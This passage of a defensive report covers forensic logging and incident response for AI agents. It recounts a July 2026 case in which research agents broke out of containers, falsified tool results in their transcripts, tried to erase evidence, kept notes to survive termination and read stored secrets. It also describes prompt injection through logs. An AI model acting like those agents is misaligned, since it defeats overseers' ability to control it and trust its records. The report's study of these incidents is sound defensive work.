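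This slows the shop down, because the model can't follow a lead into another log until someone fetches it. The shop also has to display the answer as plain text, because a link or image in it could leak data by the route that Google closed. Even an isolated model can give a false answer. Pandey and Bhujang's experiments showed this with GPT-4o-mini, which had no tools.

Telling a model not to act is easier than removing its tools, but less reliable. In LogJack, an instruction not to carry out fixes nearly eliminated the attack for seven of the eight models, whereas Tenet's instructions to ignore untrusted data did not stop the agents it tested. Part of the difference may be that a model has to identify untrusted data before it can ignore it, but doesn't have to do so to follow a ban on all fixes. An operator who can ban all fixes can usually also remove the tools for making them.

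### Fixed answers and checkable citations

The shop could have the model fill in a form instead of writing a free summary. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, this cut the success rate of fake-structure attacks on summaries from 96% to 38%. But a form restricts what the model can write without controlling how it reaches its decision. When the model classified events, false claims of authority succeeded more often with fixed answers (33%) than with labelled fields alone (15%). The form also leaves no room for unexpected findings, such as a second customer's address in the transcript.

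Each answer should therefore come with evidence that someone can check. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI in network and system operations, calls a summary unsafe to act on if nobody can trace it to log lines and timestamps. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless, though they did not test this. A simple program could look up each citation and show who could write to that field. If the model reports that a supervisor approved the refund and cites the ticket, the analyst can then see that the claim came from the customer.

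### Cleaning fields while keeping the original

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield that removes outsiders' text before a model reads the log. During setup, it sends a unique marker through every input an outsider can reach, then searches the logs for the marker to find the fields outsiders can write to. It then creates a template for each affected type of entry. When an agent requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell if one user caused 50 errors.

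None of the earlier attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield. To test whether its cleaning made the agent less effective, they gave the agent 12 ordinary faults, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the cleaning and 17 of 36 with it. So few runs can't rule out a larger loss, and the faults, such as a wrongly configured port, had little to do with text written by users. The defence fails if the setup misses an input or if the attacker can reach the model by another route.

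In the refund case, AIOpsShield may remove the evidence. A model that sees "Ticket#7" in place of the customer's message can still work out the order of the tool calls, but it can't find a planted instruction that caused the refund. The shop could use the cleaned copy for the order of calls and give the original ticket to a person or an isolated model.

This is possible only if the organization still has the original log. AIOpsShield cleans the copy on its way to the agent and leaves the stored log unchanged. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, took a different approach after researchers found that outsiders could write text into its logs. Its new version cleans or shortens the affected values, according to PointGuard AI's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw Creates Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*. If a program does this before it writes the log and keeps no other copy, an investigator cannot recover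 what it removed. Deleting suspicious phrases from a stored log is worse, because it removes the words that would show an attack took place.

### Checking a proposed fix

An agent that investigates incidents may propose a change, but someone else should approve it. Shah suggests a policy program that lets the agent read logs freely, requires a person's approval for changes, and blocks shell commands and changes to access rights. Shah did not measure the effect, but expects this to prevent most of the LogJack attacks because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the planted text. Each approval does take an engineer's time during an incident.

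A hurried engineer may approve a bad fix because it looks well researched. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, agents looked up real details of the system, such as the exact version of its web server, and added them to the false diagnosis. An outsider would not have known those details, so the diagnosis looks like the result of a real investigation. The researchers did not test how often this would fool people.

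The engineer therefore needs to see the original log lines behind the proposal and know who could have written them. The engineer should also confirm the main claim from a source the attacker could not write to. For a software change, that could be the manufacturer's documentation. If the model recommends closing the refund case on the grounds that a supervisor approved the payment, the engineer should look for the approval in the payment system or ask the supervisor.

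## Keeping records truthful when the agent can reach them

An engineer who checks a proposed fix against the original log lines needs those lines to be accurate. They may be wrong because someone changed or deleted an entry after the harness wrote it, or because the harness never wrote one. They can also be wrong when nobody has touched them, if the recording software received false information and saved it faithfully. Each problem needs its own safeguard:

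| Problem | In the refund case | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Altered record | An employee changes $84.20 to $48.20 in the log a week later | A tamper-evident log, with a recent hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) in someone else's hands |
| Omitted record | The refund goes through, but the logging software writes nothing | Comparison with the payment system's records, and regular tests of the logging |
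| Faithful record of a false event | The agent issues a refund but makes the harness record a parcel lookup | Recording at a point the agent can't control, and comparison with other sources |

### Falsified results in July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scoring program to read their transcripts, so they tried to control what the transcripts showed. METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Every case it found was a small test. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". At first the agents could only add false text to a genuine result. By July 11 they could replace the whole result, and later that day they could make a transcript show one command while the system ran another.

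An agent had to prepare the falsification through ordinary tool calls, which its transcript recorded, so an investigator who finds these preparations knows from which point to distrust the results. But the preparations are hard to find, so 96 is a minimum. More skilful falsification would be harder to spot than the tests were. METR looked for subtler or more extensive cases and found none. It argues that agents able to hide their tampering completely would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind.

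Many agents also wanted to remove evidence that was already in their transcripts. They could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, and often did, but a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts that investigators read. The agents usually realised that the files they could reach were not the ones that mattered. METR found no successful edit to an earlier part of a real transcript up to July 13. It can't rule out later edits, because agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure over the following six days.

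These agents had their own reasons for tampering, but an outsider could also instruct an agent to tamper. *When the AI lies to its own logs* points out that if an agent can write to its own logs, a prompt injection can tell it to suppress or falsify entries.

### Did the tampering affect OpenAI's logs?

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict METR, which reports that agents altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

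Both can be true if OpenAI means that no agent interfered with the logging system. That system would then have recorded exactly what the agent's environment returned, which was false. OpenAI's monitors may instead have read a different log, which captured the results at a point the agents could not reach. METR seems to have assumed otherwise, since it guessed that a scoring model, if OpenAI used one, would have read transcripts like METR's. OpenAI may also have had other attempts in mind. Its statement comes from a broader discussion of how the models cheated, and its examples include malicious code in the grader's container.

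The claim about graders is easy to accept, because OpenAI scored ExploitGym without reading transcripts. The claim about monitors matters more. OpenAI says the agents described these deceptions very openly in their chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might recognise a false result that a monitor reading only commands and results could miss.

The logging system most likely worked correctly but recorded some false results. If so, OpenAI's statement is accurate about the system but understates the risk that someone reading the logs would be misled. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what its monitors received for one of the 96 transcripts.

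### Events that never reached the log

A missing log entry leaves nothing to inspect, so people may discover the omission only by accident. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman was testing software that used the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that had the EchoLeak flaw. The log is supposed to show which files Copilot has read on a user's behalf. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman describes how Copilot sometimes summarised a file without its access appearing in the log. A user could cause this for any file by asking Copilot not to include a link. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving a record of which ones.

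Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17. It told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers, even though the gap could also occur by chance and many of their logs were probably incomplete. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which Copilot was asked for a summary without a link or reference, and the audit record listed the files that Copilot had consulted.

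Nobody had altered the Copilot log, so a check for later changes would have found nothing wrong. An investigator would normally look for a second record of the same event, but the audit log was not designed to contain one. When Copilot opens a file for a user, the log records a Copilot interaction but no ordinary file access. If the file store had also logged every read, an investigator could have compared the two logs and found the reads with no Copilot entry.

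Operators can also test for missing log entries. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, a monitoring company, created a test agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. They made changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged, waited 24 hours and searched the log. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that four kinds of change left no entry: changing how users sign in to an agent, changing whether the operator logs its conversations, sharing the agent, and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, switched off conversation logging, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously. The operator would have had no record of the changes or the conversation.

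Microsoft fixed all four by October, but in November the researchers found that two were missing again. One later reappeared some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. An operator should therefore repeat such tests regularly, including after a supplier reports a fix. Datadog Security Labs suggests searching the sign-in logs from the period of the gap, which can show who was using Copilot Studio but not what they changed.

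Part of a run can go missing too. In July 2026, some of the agents' containers reset unexpectedly, which erased recent activity from their transcripts. Some agents considered causing a reset deliberately to erase evidence. METR saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful attempt would have erased some of the evidence that it happened. Messages on the agents' board survived the resets because the board was on another system. One agent timed the resets by setting up a program that posted regular signals to the board until its container reset. An operator can similarly have the harness send a signal to an outside server every minute. A missing signal then shows when recording stopped, though not what happened in the meantime.

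### Hash chains

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. The method works only if finding two texts with the same hash is impractical.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

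```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i)
```

Here m_i is entry i, H is the hash function, and the two vertical bars mean joining the two pieces of data before hashing them. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

In the refund run, m_1 is the account lookup, m_2 the policy search, m_3 the refund and m_4 the message to the customer. If an employee changes $84.20 to $48.20 in m_3, the entry no longer matches the stored h_3. The employee can calculate a new h_3, but h_4 depends on h_3, so the employee would also have to replace h_4 and every later hash.

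Someone who controls the whole log can do that in moments, because anyone can calculate a hash. The chain is therefore useful only if someone else holds a recent hash. Suppose the shop emails h_4 to its accountant that evening. The employee can still rewrite the log, but its fourth hash will no longer match the accountant's copy. The accountant needs only those 32 bytes and never has to see a customer's data. The copy also exposes a shortened log. Without m_4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, but the chain ends before the hash that the accountant holds. (The shop can also build the chain from hashes of the entries instead of their text, which lets it delete the text later without breaking the chain.)

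### Keys that change with every entry

Between one email to the accountant and the next, an intruder can still rewrite the newest entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, reduce this risk with a secret key that changes after every entry, an approach that cryptographers call forward security. The logging machine starts with a key, A_0, which a trusted machine elsewhere also knows. For each entry, it does the following:

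```
z_i     = MAC(A_i, h_i)
A_(i+1) = H(A_i)
```

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a value that only someone with the key can produce. The machine stores the code z_i with the entry, calculates the next key and permanently erases the old one. Recovering an earlier key would mean running the hash function backwards, which is impractical.

If an agent takes over the logging machine just after entry 500, it finds the key A_501 and can write convincing entries from then on. But it can't change entry 300 and produce a valid code for it, because A_300 no longer exists on that machine. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can recalculate every key and check every code. Schneier and Kelsey also derive each entry's encryption key from its authentication key, so the agent can't read the older entries either.

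Schneier and Kelsey write that cryptography can't stop an intruder from deleting log entries. It can only ensure that the trusted machine notices the deletion the next time it communicates with the compromised one. Preventing deletion takes something that nobody can erase electronically, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. No method can protect the entries that the compromised machine writes after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what it writes.

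The scheme is meant for machines that are often offline. If the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted one, it can send each entry there immediately, and an intruder who arrives later can't change the trusted copy. An agent that uses a rented model has to be online to work, so the shop should normally send the agent's entries to the log server immediately. Changing keys can then protect the entries that pile up when the connection to that server fails. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines regularly record each other's latest hashes, so that an intruder can't rewrite one machine's log undetected without rewriting the others too.

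### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a long hash chain is slow because an auditor who holds only the latest hash needs data on every entry from that one to the end of the chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree to avoid this. The logging software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash remains, called the root.

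A tree with eight entries has eight hashes at the bottom, then four, then two, then the root. To prove that the refund is entry 3, the software gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final value equals the root.

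Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. For a full tree with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In a hash chain of the same length, a randomly chosen entry has about 524,000 entries after it on average, and their hashes alone would take up 16.8 MB. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced proofs of about 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. (Their proofs also include a path to the newest entry, which can double the number of hashes.) The shop could use such a proof to show a regulator that a particular refund was in its log without handing over other customers' transcripts.

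The operator may be the one with a reason to cheat. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of an operator who enters something today and wants to remove it tomorrow. To guard against this, Crosby and Wallach's design can also prove that a later version of a log contains everything in an earlier one. If the shop publishes a root on Monday and another on Friday, an auditor can confirm that Monday's entries are still there and unchanged. Auditors should also compare roots with each other, because a dishonest shop could keep two logs and show one to customers and the other to a regulator.

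The prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core in 2009, so speed is not an obstacle. It is harder to get someone to do the checking. Crosby and Wallach argue that every published root needs some chance of being audited, because an operator who knows that nobody will check can change entries freely. The agents of July 2026 had a similar problem with signatures. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on the message board, at least 19 agents published keys and some began signing their messages. However, METR found an agent that apparently acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

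### Recording outside the agent's reach

If OpenAI had stored the July 2026 transcripts in a perfect hash chain, the falsified results would have passed every check, because they were already false when they entered the log. The operator therefore also needs records from places the agent does not control. For the refund, the shop could use four:

| Source | What it can show | What it can't settle |
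|---|---|---|
| Harness, running outside the agent's container | Which tool call the model requested and what result it received | Whether the result was true |
| Network gateway | When something connected to the payment system and how much data it sent | Usually, what an encrypted request contained |
| Identity system | Which account obtained access, and when | Whether the account's rightful user was behind it |
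| Payment system | The amount, recipient and time of the refund | Why the agent issued it |

An agent that has taken over its container can falsify what the container returns to the harness, but it would have to break into the payment system to falsify the payment record as well.

The shop should compare these records routinely, without waiting for a complaint. Every night, a program could match the refunds in the payment system with the refund calls in the harness log, using an identifier saved in both. If a refund has no matching call, either the harness failed to record the call or something bypassed the harness. If a call has no matching refund, the payment may have failed, or the agent may have received a false confirmation. If the amounts differ, at least one record is wrong. The program can't determine which explanation is correct, but an engineer can start investigating the next morning,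 while the other evidence still exists.

OpenAI's alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from records of this kind, which showed a scan of the internal network and unusual calls related to the identity system. Neither alert depended on what the agents' transcripts contained. OpenAI has since announced a common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems. It covers identity, networks and the software that manages the machines, and adds sensors on the machines themselves. OpenAI also recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once, and warns that models may attack the controls.

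Two logs are independent only if no single fault or intruder can corrupt both. If the harness and the gateway send their records through the same collector, both sets can be lost if it fails. Office 365 for IT Pros lists three ways to retrieve details of Copilot interactions: the audit log, compliance records in the user's mailbox, and a programming interface. Comparing them may reveal a missing entry, but all three come from Microsoft's service, so one fault in how Copilot reports its activity could affect them all.

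A separate system can also keep a false record if the information it receives is false. When the agents of July 2026 used forged administrator tokens, a server log that named only the account behind each request would have attributed their actions to an administrator. The operator can detect forged tokens by comparing the tokens in use with a list of those the server has issued. The operator has to keep this list where the agents can't write to it, since an agent with administrator rights could otherwise add its own token.

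## Stopping an agent without destroying the evidence

When an operator stops an agent, records on separate systems survive, but anything that exists only on the agent's own machine may not. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, places collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity in the same stage of a response. Some ways of stopping an agent let the operator do both, but others force a choice between them.

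### Six ways to stop an agent

An operator can act on the agent's process, context, credentials, network connection or model. The speeds below are typical when the operator has prepared the control in advance.

| Method | Speed | What can still go wrong | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Seconds | Programs the agent started may keep running, and management software may restart the agent | Working memory, including any context the harness has not saved, and often temporary files |
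| Clear the context | Seconds | The agent keeps its tools and credentials, and may recover its plan from saved notes | The text that led the model to act, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds for one key, hours or days for all of them | Tokens already issued may work until they expire, and the agent may hold other keys | Almost none, if the operator disables accounts instead of deleting them |
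| Cut the network | Seconds | The agent can still delete local files, and jobs it started elsewhere continue | Replies in transit, and any logs that travel over the same connection |
| Freeze the process or machine | Seconds | Requests already sent still take effect, and half-finished work may block other software | Little, though open connections usually time out |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes to days | Agents on other models continue, as do programs already running | No past records, but investigators can no longer question or rerun the model |

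Ending an agent's process may not stop the programs it started. In the July 2026 case, METR traced one message on the agents' board to an agent's background program, which posted it about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript ended. METR thinks that the agent was probably still running and that the end of its transcript is missing, but the program may have kept running after the agent stopped.

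Clearing an agent's context can hinder investigators more than it hinders the agent. The container resets of that July also returned the agents to an earlier state, so some agents backed up their notes on the message board. One agent found messages it had sent and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes similar posts on the German wiki about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated.

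Revoking credentials works only if the operator knows which ones the agent has. The security training organisation SANS suggests that operators ask how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper". Even replacing every credential may fail if the agent has a signing key and can issue new tokens, as OpenAI's agents could.

A milder response is to take away only the dangerous tools. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises operators to switch a misused agent to read-only tools or require approval for high-impact actions, and to keep containment reversible. The shop could remove the refund tool and let the agent keep answering questions about parcels. This is enough for a mistaken refund, but not for an agent that has broken into other systems.

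### A default order

In most incidents, the operator should cut the agent's network access and credentials, freeze it, copy it, and only then shut it down. A draft playbook from AI Investigations, an unaffiliated website, gives much the same order. The playbook carries little authority, but its reasoning is sound: cutting access and freezing the agent stop most of the harm without erasing the evidence to be copied.

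Suppose the support agent issues an unwanted refund of $84.20 every four seconds, and copying its memory takes 30 seconds. If the shop copies first, the agent issues about seven more refunds (30 ÷ 4 = 7.5), which cost $589.40. If the shop first blocks the agent at the payment gateway, which takes two seconds, the agent issues at most one more. The shop can then take ten minutes to copy the memory without losing more money. The order matters more when many agents run at once, because a thousand agents working at this speed would take about 7,500 actions during a 30-second copy.

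The shop should cut the agent's network access from outside its machine, where the agent can't undo it, but leave open a one-way connection to the log server. Otherwise the last few records may never leave the machine. The shop should also freeze the agent within seconds of the cut. Brezinski and Killalea, whose guidelines recommend collecting short-lived evidence first, warn that some programs wipe evidence when they detect that they are offline. An agent with a rented model can't plan a new step once it loses its connection to the provider, but a script it has already written can still delete files.

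Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* says the most common mistake in such incidents is fixing the problem before preserving the evidence. Engineers trying to help can easily do this by restarting the agent, updating its model or clearing its context. Each step may restore service but also remove the evidence that would explain the failure.

### When to break the order

The operator should end the agent immediately if cutting it off and freezing it would be too slow or would not stop the harm. Roval AI recommends a destructive stop only when continued operation would do more harm than losing the evidence. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026) uses the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. At that rate, spending 30 seconds copying evidence before stopping the software would have cost nearly $5 million. AI Investigations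 advises operators who end an agent this way to capture the screen first if possible, and to record the exact time and who made the decision.

An agent that controls the machine around it may be able to block or fake a freeze. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machines, and two days later one of them could pause the process that handled its tool calls and replace it with a fake. In such cases, the operator has to act from a level the agent has not reached, by pausing the virtual machine from its host or, if the agent has reached the host too, by switching the host off.

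Freezing an agent can also cause damage. If the agent is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, freezing it may leave some records in both and lock the rest. When the operation is harmless and nearly complete, it may be better for the shop to let it finish. If the harness has already saved every context and tool call elsewhere, a simple support agent may hold nothing else worth copying, so the shop can end it immediately.

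### What a snapshot contains

A container is a group of programs that share the host's operating system but can normally access only their own files and processes. The host freezes a container by giving its programs no processor time. Standard tools can then save the container's files, but not the programs' memory. Saving the memory requires a checkpoint, which also records the files each program has open and its exact position in its code. Freezing a single process is riskier than freezing the whole container, because other programs started by the agent may keep running.

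A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. The software that runs it can pause its processors and write its memory to a file. It usually saves the disk by leaving the existing contents unchanged and writing later changes to a new file, which takes only a moment. Saving memory takes longer. At 500 MB a second, 16 GB takes 32 seconds. Many cloud services offer snapshots that cover only the disk, so the shop should check in advance that it can save memory too.

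The false "SPOOFTEST" result in July 2026 came from a background program that an agent had set up outside its container. A snapshot of the container would have missed that program, but a snapshot of the whole virtual machine would probably have included it.

Neither kind of snapshot captures a model that runs at a provider. *AI Agent Incident Response in Cloud-Native Environments* (Rozen, 2026) notes that a standard container image also lacks the prompt, the retrieved context, the tool calls and the model's outputs. A snapshot that includes memory may recover some of this text, because the harness assembles the context before sending it. But the harness may have discarded earlier contexts, and some providers store the conversation themselves, so the harness holds only an identifier. The snapshot also lacks any reasoning the provider withholds and any reply the model was still writing. The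 shop should therefore send the provider the identifiers of the relevant requests immediately and ask it to preserve whatever it still has.

A memory snapshot is dangerous to keep because it contains the secrets the agent was using. These may include passwords, access tokens, the keys to encrypted connections, and customer data that the shop encrypts on disk but the agent needs in readable form. A thief could extract the payment system's key from the support agent's snapshot and start issuing refunds. This is another reason to revoke credentials before copying, so that the keys in the snapshot no longer work. The snapshot still needs encrypted storage because revoking credentials doesn't protect customer data such as addresses.

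An agent restored from a snapshot resumes where it stopped, so if it was about to issue a refund, it will try to do so. Investigators should restore the snapshot only on an isolated network, with dummy tools in place of the real ones.

### What container resets erased

The July 2026 case offers a rare measurement of how much evidence is lost when a container is reset to an earlier state and nobody has made a copy. METR estimates that after agents found the message board, resets removed 3% to 4% of their activity from the transcripts. METR took the resets whose length it could estimate with some confidence, assumed the rest were similar, and calculated the share of the agents' running time that resets had erased. This gave 7.5%, which METR considers an overestimate of the lost activity. OpenAI removed METR's reasons for thinking so from the published report, so readers can't check them.

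When METR tried to trace 100 messages to their authors, two came from periods that a reset had erased, which is consistent with the lower figure. But the same agent wrote both messages, and even if they had been independent, two in 100 would be compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

An average of 3% to 4% may also understate how serious this kind of loss is, because a reset erases the most recent activity. When an operator stops an agent because of something it has just done, investigators most need the record of the last few minutes.

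### OpenAI's decisions from June 27 to July 20

After the June 27 alert, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. Two days later, agents used plug-ins to run their own code on the package server, the first time OpenAI can confirm they did so.

A pause on June 27 would have done little harm, because no customer depended on the ExploitGym test and OpenAI could have resumed it later. An operator may have a reason to let an agent continue, such as learning how it works, but OpenAI gives none. In its report, OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, objects to the choice of "could" over "should". The objection is fair for June 27, because the responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and a route into other parts of the network.

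OpenAI handled the evidence better on July 5, after the agents' traffic knocked the server out. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and later that day took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement was running by 01:16 the next morning.

Preserving the evidence did not prevent a repeat, because the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood it. According to OpenAI, on-call responders had found the message board on June 27, but those leaders did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. Staff blocked the known flaws and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the public internet through the new server at 00:06 on July 8, less than two days after the server came online. NIST, NSA and CISA treat verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume as a separate practice.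 To do this, an operator has to know what the agents were doing as well as which flaw they used.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. They also took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. At 17:11, containers and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted. In its chronology, OpenAI does not identify who did this. If the agents did it, the delay led to lost evidence as well as exposed secrets. The UK AI Security Institute took about an hour to stop its tests and isolate the affected machines, according to OpenAI, though it may have had far fewer agents to deal with.

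Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of containers that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines they knew of and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Rebuilding was sensible because an intruder with full control of a machine can hide from a clean-up. But reinstalling a machine overwrites the traces of what the intruder did, and OpenAI does not say whether it first copied the disks or memory.

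OpenAI did save two other sources of evidence. It copied the message board that day and arranged to preserve the agents' files at the outside hosting service before removing them from public view. If OpenAI had simply deleted those files, which held the Hugging Face credentials, it might have taken longer to discover that its agents were behind the attack.

### Investigating a withdrawn model

OpenAI then withdrew the research model behind most of the attack. By July 23, it had reportedly shut down all work on that family of models and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down a version it had missed.

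METR's investigators arrived that evening and could not query the model. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. They could read what the agents had written but could not test their own explanation of it. For example, with the model and a context saved just before an agent joined the attack, they could have added a sentence saying no scorer would read the transcript, then measured how often the agent still joined. They had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had played only a small part in the attack.

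Locking the model away was still a reasonable precaution, and unlike deletion it lets OpenAI restore access later. An operator could let investigators question a withdrawn model by preparing an isolated machine where it has no tools and no network connection. Decrypting the weights again would give a thief another chance to steal them, but the model could only return text, so it could not repeat the attack.

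An organization that uses a provider's model has less control, because the provider may retire the version involved in the incident at any time. The organization should run any experiments that need that version soon after the incident.

### Quarantining long-term memory

Many agents have a long-term memory made up of notes from earlier runs, which the harness adds to the context of later ones. Suppose a customer's ticket led the support agent to save the note "Late parcels earn a full refund without approval." Stopping the agent leaves the note in place, and the next run may read it. Deleting the note may stop the refunds, but it also removes the evidence of when the agent saved it, which ticket it came from and which runs used it.

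The shop should first stop all agents from reading or writing to the memory, then copy all of it, including timestamps and the history of who read what. Only then should it clean the working version. If agents can still write during the clean-up, they may undo it. eSecurity Planet reports that when the German wiki's administrator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. Making the wiki read-only first would have prevented this.

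*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proposes an agent memory that can quarantine entries. The memory stores entries in an append-only log, linked by a keyed hash chain. A separate rule determines which entries the harness may put back into the context. If an entry is no longer trusted, it stays in the log for investigators, but the agent stops receiving it. The operator can also restore the memory to an earlier state without resetting the counters that the safety controls rely on.

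Cleaning one agent's memory may not be enough. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), moving a private entry into shared memory can give a second agent access to evidence collected for a different task. The shop therefore also has to check other agents' memories, including summaries that repeat the false refund rule in different words. The survey warns that strong penalties on untrusted sources can also exclude legitimate evidence, so if the shop instead distrusted everything from outside, it might reject a customer's new address. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking evidence through agent runs, describes this kind of recovery as an open challenge, because most existing systems focus on detecting or blocking unsafe behaviour.

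### Automatic termination

The main reason to let software end an agent without waiting for a person is speed. If the support agent acts every four seconds and an engineer takes five minutes to answer an alert, the agent can take 75 more actions. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. If staff had followed this rule on July 19, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The company is also building software to end evaluations if nobody responds to an alert quickly.

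OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because the company made it after learning what to look for.

Automatic termination can also destroy evidence needlessly. If a detector wrongly flags one run in 1,000 and the shop handles 5,000 tickets a day, the software will end about five harmless runs daily. An attacker who learns what triggers the detector could trigger it deliberately to disrupt customer support or erase the traces of an attack.

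Continuous recording on another machine prevents most of this loss. If the harness saves each context before sending it to the model and each tool call before running it, ending the agent loses little more than the current step, which in this example is about four seconds of work. In ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, the security manager Steve Tidwell proposes that software automatically suspend the agent's privileges and that the logs go to isolated storage that nobody can overwrite. One proposed trigger is the agent's handling of "canary" data (marked records planted as a trap), which is easy to check. Another is a deviation of more than 15% from the agent's usual logic, which would be hard to apply because Tidwell does not explain how to measure it.

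Recording an agent from outside still misses programs in memory, temporary files and any keys the agent has collected. These matter a great deal after an intrusion, though hardly at all after a mistaken refund. If an agent can run its own code, the software should therefore automatically cut its network access and freeze it, and end it only if the freeze fails. This is almost as fast as ending the agent, and an engineer can often resume the run after a false alarm.

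The shop also needs a way to keep working while the agent is frozen. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and recommends a containment plan for that period. The shop could decide before launch that its staff will issue refunds by hand until investigators find the cause.

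## Storing evidence so that few can read it

Until an investigation ends, the shop has to keep its evidence readable to investigators and useless to thieves, for whom a complete agent log is "a high-value target", as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts it. The shop can protect its logs in six steps, each of which costs investigators something:

| Step | Protects against | Cost to an investigation |
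|---|---|---|
| Store searchable metadata apart from content | Everyday access to customers' messages | Nobody can search the text of every run for a phrase |
| Remove known secrets before saving | A working password in every copy of the record | The software may remove evidence by mistake |
| Encrypt each run to a public key | Theft of the collector, the storage or a backup | Investigators have to decrypt a run before reading it |
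| Require two people to open a run | One dishonest or careless insider | Delay, especially at night |
| Keep content for less time than metadata | A growing store of old customer data | Less evidence when someone discovers an incident late |
| Erase by destroying keys | Forgotten copies | Nobody can undo a mistaken erasure |

### Searchable metadata and separate content

For each run, the metadata would include an identifier, the times, the tools the agent called, whether each call succeeded, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy pages. The content is everything else, including the ticket, the tool results and the model's reasoning. Engineers search the metadata for suspicious runs and request the content of only those.

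Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, built a log of this kind from 45 real sessions in which one developer used a coding agent. For each event, their software recorded details such as the type, time and outcome. It replaced file paths with hashes and left out prompts, messages, commands and file contents. The log was 20% the size of the transcripts, but it still showed that 40 of 3,548 requested file edits had never succeeded, and it showed which sessions had used files from earlier ones.

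The study also shows a weakness of metadata. Khan and K S estimated how often the agent finished editing code without checking its work. Their first set of rules gave 42% and their fourth gave 25%, partly because the first set did not count some commands as checks. They could correct the rules because they still had the transcripts. An investigator who has only metadata must trust the categories that the software assigned during the run.

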